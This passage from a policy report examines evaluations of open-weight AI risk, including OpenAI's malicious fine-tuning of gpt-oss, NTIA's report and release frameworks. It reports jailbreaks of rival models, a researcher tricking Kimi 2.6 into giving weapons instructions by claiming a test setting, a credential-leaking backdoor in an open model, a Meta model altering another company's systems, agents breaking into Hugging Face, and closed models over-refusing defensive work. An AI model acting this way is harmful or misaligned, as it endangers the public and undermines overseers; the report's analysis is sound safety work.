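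The lead on TroubleshootingBench was statistically significant even before retraining. It could matter because a model that is better at finding mistakes might have helped some of the novices who failed in Active Site's laboratory trial. But gpt-oss answered only about a quarter of the benchmark's questions correctly.

The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI did not retrain the rival models or let them browse on its internal tests. OpenAI says it used jailbreak prompts to get past their refusals on the threat questions. The rivals might have scored higher with the same treatment as gpt-oss. OpenAI answered that it lacked the capacity to retrain every model, and that most of the differences favoured gpt-oss, so any rival that still scored higher was probably more capable. The unequal treatment would tend to exaggerate what gpt-oss added, so this is a fair defence of the conclusion about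 marginal risk, but it has no bearing on whether gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms.

### A threshold outsiders could not see

OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps novices, but it tested gpt-oss with written questions rather than a trial with novices. The questions stand in for difficult steps in making a threat, and most are harmless in themselves. Without a human trial, nobody can tell from a score of 28 per cent on ProtocolQA how many people could succeed in a laboratory with the model's help.

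METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for how the written tests would determine whether a model counted as High. It observed that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and missed it only on ProtocolQA, so that test seemed especially important to the decision. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement from test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. After METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain the reasons for them.

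The outside reviewers also recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying that the test provided a safety signal that no other test did. Keeping an imperfect test may be better than having none for that skill. But if OpenAI relies this much on one test, outsiders need to know what score would have stopped the release.

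### Who checked OpenAI's work

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a co-author of the Illinois hacking studies, to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. In response, OpenAI added training data on laboratory errors, built TroubleshootingBench from unpublished material, and reported refusals separately from wrong answers. METR also mentions that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and that OpenAI corrected it and retested every model.

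METR reviewed documents and transcripts and did not repeat the experiments. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, although it removed one reference to a confidential draft. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and OpenAI did not ask it to judge the merits of releasing the weights. METR considered five of its own six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, about clear criteria, only partly addressed.

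A reviewer suggested measuring how well open models could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give, which would have come closer to how an attacker might work. OpenAI rejected the proposal, saying that closed models hardly ever refused its harmless-sounding biology questions, so the comparison would reveal little. That reason may no longer hold. In a later evaluation of another model, SecureBio reported that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 per cent of its questions on pathogens and molecular biology, yet scored higher than the tested model on those they answered. An open-weight model that answers everything could now be useful to an attacker even if it knows less.

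OpenAI did not publish the retrained models, but the original gpt-oss weights are public, so other researchers can do their own retraining. A clearly higher score than OpenAI's would show that OpenAI had underestimated the worst case.

### The decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in biology or hacking, even after retraining. OpenAI published the weights on August 5, 2025, after postponing the release in July for more safety testing. It wrote that the results had contributed to its decision to release them. The abstract of the paper's ICLR 2026 conference version instead states that the results led OpenAI to believe that the "net new harm" from the release was limited. Because the experiments measured test scores rather than harm, that conclusion also depends on OpenAI's judgement of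 what the scores mean.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel called the approach sensible on its face but objected that it relied on a standard that keeps changing and on OpenAI's own rules, without external oversight. OpenAI sought outside advice, but its advisers could not have stopped the release. Özcan and colleagues also reported that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed had since appeared. OpenAI had assumed that people would make such versions, so their existence does not contradict its estimate.

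The comparison holds only for August 2025. SecureBio has since reported that frontier models surpass human experts on its biology tests and are still improving, and stronger open-weight models such as Kimi K2.6 can now be downloaded, so the extra risk from gpt-oss has probably shrunk. But the gpt-oss results don't show that those newer models are safe. They would need their own tests with malicious fine-tuning.

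OpenAI also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases can add up. If ten releases in a row each scored 3 points above the previous best open-weight model, every developer could call its own contribution small, but the best open-weight score would have risen by 30 points.

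## How closed-model evidence is used to judge open releases

Before deciding to publish the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI could test the model as an attacker might. Governments have usually had to rely on existing studies to judge open releases, and in 2024 many of those studies were about closed models. That July, NTIA (2024) published the report on open weights that President Biden had requested in an executive order. Its chapter on public safety cites several of the studies described above, sometimes for claims they do not support.

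### The evidence behind NTIA's report

NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift in biology compared with information on the internet, but cited no trial to support this. The statement's only footnote names AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, as a possible exception.

RAND's trial, in which small teams planned attacks with and without chatbots, appears in five other footnotes. NTIA reasonably cites it for the statement that nobody knew how much open models add to what closed models and search engines already provide. It also cites the trial for the claim that people can fine-tune open models on specialist data, although RAND's teams did not retrain the chatbots they used.

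RAND's trial was too small for its null result to support the claim about uplift. An accurate claim would have been that trials had not yet detected a significant uplift.

NTIA acknowledged that earlier tests might not cover all open models, or closed models whose weights could later become public. It also did not know how the risk from jailbreaking a future closed model would compare with that from altering an open one. These doubts are hard to reconcile with its unqualified statement about current models.

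The chapter's most direct biological evidence about open weights concerns Evo, a model trained on DNA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The work may not have been malicious, since gene therapy uses these viruses, but it supports the Center's point that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final" once the weights are public.

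On hacking, NTIA relied partly on the Illinois studies. It accurately described the website experiments as initial evidence about closed-weight models but did not mention that the open-weight models in the same experiments had all failed, the most relevant result for a report on open weights. NTIA cited the second Illinois study when it suggested that fine-tuning could help attackers, but that study did not test fine-tuning.

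NTIA also cited a report of real misuse, in which criminals used Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details. NTIA's main text says that the model "may have helped", while a footnote says that it "has already helped". Even if it did help, a single case cannot show whether the criminals needed an open model. NTIA concluded that the marginal risk in hacking was uncertain, and thought that phishing and similar deception might account for most of that risk in the near term.

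### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to settle whether the government should restrict open weights. It recommended leaving current models unrestricted and keeping the option to restrict some kinds later. In the meantime, the government would collect evidence, maintain a set of risk indicators and decide what level of each should prompt a change in policy.

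According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), NTIA acknowledged that its report offers "relatively little insight" into future open models. NTIA added that even with a perfect forecast of their performance, the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to quantify.

Uncertainty alone does not favour monitoring over restriction. Someone more worried about irreversible mistakes could use the same evidence to argue for delay, since a developer can publish weights later but cannot take them back. But delay would also deny researchers and small companies access to models that might turn out to be harmless. NTIA's approach depends on the government noticing a change in time and being ready to act. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that government bodies, including NTIA,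 recognised restriction as an option but had no clear mechanism for moving to it.

### Where governments stand

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025. By August 2026, his administration had started a voluntary safety review of new AI models, but it apparently excluded open-weight ones. The opinion article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) cautioned that little was publicly known about the programme and attributed the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. They had been fighting proposals to restrict Chinese open models. Some officials wanted these restrictions in retaliation for alleged copying from American closed models.

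MacCarthy opposes banning open models in general but wants the review to include them. One of his examples is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta that altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no reason to exempt it from the same testing on that account. The incident is a good reason to test version 1.2, although it does not show that the new version would misbehave in the same way.

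Reviews of open models can include altered versions, as OpenAI's review of gpt-oss did. This answers the common objection that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, but this is a weaker answer because, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, only a closed provider can detect and stop them.

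MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. He argues that US law could apply to the hosting sites and cloud companies where most people get these models, but that enforcing a ban at facilities abroad would require cooperation with other countries, especially China.

Other governments have written rules that cover open models, though few of them concern open weights specifically. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe the position in July 2025:

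- The EU's AI Act applied to both open and closed general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice encouraged developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because monitoring afterwards is so difficult.
- China's 2023 rules on generative AI also applied to both kinds, but mainly addressed content, intellectual property and users' rights.
- The UK tested advanced models through its AI Security Institute but had no framework aimed at open weights.

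Tse and colleagues report that China's cybersecurity standards committee has since called on developers and open-source communities to agree on rules for warning users and prohibiting certain uses. They add that under the EU code, someone who changes a model enough can become its legal provider. That person is then responsible for the altered copy, provided that the authorities can identify them.

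### What developers test and report

With so few specific rules, much depends on what developers choose to test. Paskov and colleagues at RAND argue that existing evaluations were designed largely for closed models and don't account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four practices, which they call proportional evaluation, and checked whether developers followed them for 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Developers followed all four practices for one family and none of them for most families.

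Casper and colleagues had earlier examined what developers reported about safeguards. They chose the most popular model family released in 2025 by each of the ten organisations with the most model downloads on Hugging Face.

| Safeguard | Reports that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Removing unsafe training data | 6 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
| Tests of deliberately altered versions | 1 (gpt-oss) |
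| Staged release | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies of the model | 0 |

Some of the six reports devote only one to three sentences to training data. Casper and colleagues stress that the survey should not be used to score developers, because a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, and the work behind a long description may be weak. Still, if a developer reports nothing, an outsider has little evidence for deciding whether to trust a release.

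The two reviews agree, but they are not fully independent because Stephen Casper worked on both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites both groups when it says that tests with malicious fine-tuning are uncommon. It adds that researchers still do not know how to estimate the worst case rigorously, so developers have no settled method to follow.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

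In November 2026, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, published a framework for deciding on open releases. The report for Z.ai's GLM-4.5 was one of those that mentioned none of the five safeguards in the survey.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to start before training by filtering out hazardous material and estimating the "safety gap", the difference between what a model will do with and without its safeguards. They cite evidence suggesting that this gap widens as models get larger. Before release, they want developers to attack the model as a well-resourced user might, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model's abilities with those of existing tools and closed models. They also want developers to test again if the training, tools or method of release changes materially.

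Even a tampering test, which deliberately alters the model, gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could extract in the worst case. Tse and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they describe these tests as providing tighter upper bounds.

The results place a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies | Publishes the weights |
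| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers an API while evaluation continues |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example on biological threats | Suspends or postpones release |

The framework recommends lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, partly because users can make an open model more capable. If t is the score at which a model in use becomes dangerous, and g is the most that modification is likely to add, the warning level for the model as released should be

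t − g

Suppose that a score of 60 on a risk test is dangerous and that fine-tuning could add 15 points. A closed model that scores 50 through its developer's service is below the limit, but an open model that scores 45 should cause concern because users could fine-tune it to reach 60. The right margin to allow for fine-tuning varies greatly from test to test, as OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss showed.

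An open release also reaches more people, and nobody can monitor them all. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. An ordinary user who cannot remove a model's safeguards can download a copy from a professional team that has removed them. This greater exposure is a reason to lower t itself, in addition to subtracting g.

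Better defences could justify a higher threshold. If companies that make DNA check every order for dangerous sequences, for instance, biological knowledge is less useful to an attacker. Tse and colleagues therefore allow the threshold to depend on how well a society can withstand harm. But published weights can reach every country, so the threshold would have to be low enough for the least prepared society.

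Tse and colleagues recommend one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, which leaves developers a lot of discretion. METR had raised a similar concern about OpenAI's criteria. The framework's example of good practice is the staged release of Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. The delay gave defenders some time to prepare, but it did not make the published model less capable.

### Which baseline to use

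The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by experts from many countries, describes a broad consensus for judging openness by its marginal risk compared with existing alternatives. Experts still disagree about which alternatives to count. OpenAI included earlier open-weight models when it assessed gpt-oss. If earlier models count, a release that offers little beyond what people can already download adds little risk, and withholding it would not stop an attacker who could use an older model.

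The opposing concern, which Tse and colleagues share with OpenAI, is that small increases can add up over many releases. In the Epoch AI scores given earlier, for example, the best score among the listed open models rose by 18 points from Llama 2-70B in July 2023 to Phi-4 in December 2024, in steps of no more than 5 points. The total rise is more than twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability, so the danger may have grown faster or more slowly than the scores.

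Both arguments can be correct because they apply to different decisions. A developer considering one release needs to know what that release would change, so it should compare the model with those already available. A government deciding how much to spend on protecting hospitals needs to know how dangerous open models have become in total, which requires a fixed reference point. NTIA's proposed risk indicators could provide one if someone maintained them.

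Even for a single release, the latest open model can be a poor baseline for measuring added risk. Suppose two companies each have a model that scores 10 points higher than any model people can download. Each may expect the other to publish, and whichever publishes second can say that its release added no risk. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. Every later developer can then count that model's risk as part of the existing risk.

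The baseline also rises as closed models improve. Tse and colleagues recommend the most scrutiny for open models that exceed the closed frontier and the least for those well below it. GLM-5.2's hacking ability would have put it level with leading closed models in early 2026, but by July it was behind the newest ones. A developer following this rule could therefore test an equally capable model less thoroughly later, just because closed models had improved. To guard against this, Tse and colleagues ask developers to periodically review whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold.

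Comparing an open model with a closed model's abilities also leaves out the refusals that limit what an attacker can get from the closed model. The closed model's risk may also be unknown. According to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Showing that an open model is no more capable than Opus 4.6 would therefore not show that the open model is safe to publish.

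### The case for open release

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

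Hugging Face's experience that month supports them. It turned to open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on closed models, such as Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. Many safety tests treat a high refusal rate as a success, but in this case the refusals hindered the victim's investigation.

Supporters also value outside scrutiny. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that dependence on a few of them creates single points of failure. GPT-4 research lends some support to the argument about scrutiny, since most researchers can no longer repeat the original tests. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open weights would leave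 leadership in open models to other countries.

### The case against

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and NVIDIA sells the chips people use to run open ones.

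The main argument against openness is that developers lose control over how their models are used. Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. CBS News notes that such oversight is harder with open-weight models. A Hugging Face search for "abliterated", a label for models altered to stop refusing requests, returned more than 8,000 results.

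The security company Mindgard got instructions for bombs and chemical weapons from Kimi 2.6 without any such alteration. A researcher interfered with the model's system instructions and persuaded it that it was in a test environment. The exercise took a week. The result shows how weak the safeguards were, but not whether the instructions would work or how much they added to what someone could find with a search engine.

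Critics also doubt that openness helps defenders more than attackers. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful method while a defender must guard against all of them, and that defenders cannot yet fully trust AI tools in important systems. An early poll of experts suggested that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Hugging Face's investigation shows that open models can help a defender, but one case is not enough to show which side gains more.

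Some supporters of openness accept that it shifts work to the people who run the models. Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote in joint guidance, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that openness alone does not determine a system's risk. But they warned that organisations may have to supply the filters and monitoring that a closed provider would handle. They also advised checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that a downloaded file is the original. In one experiment, researchers hid a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba that made it hand over project credentials when a trigger appeared. Tests of the original model would not have revealed the backdoor in that copy.

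### Who has to prove what

The computer scientist David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The outcome of a dispute over a release may therefore depend on who has the burden of proof. Weak tests make publication more likely if critics must demonstrate danger, whereas developers required to prove safety would have no test that could do so.

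Özcan and colleagues would have developers provide credible evidence, though not proof, that the risks can be effectively mitigated. Without that evidence, models with more dangerous capabilities would face tighter limits on release. Developers could offer tests of deliberately altered versions of a model as part of this evidence, but only one of the ten developers in Casper and colleagues' survey had reported such tests.
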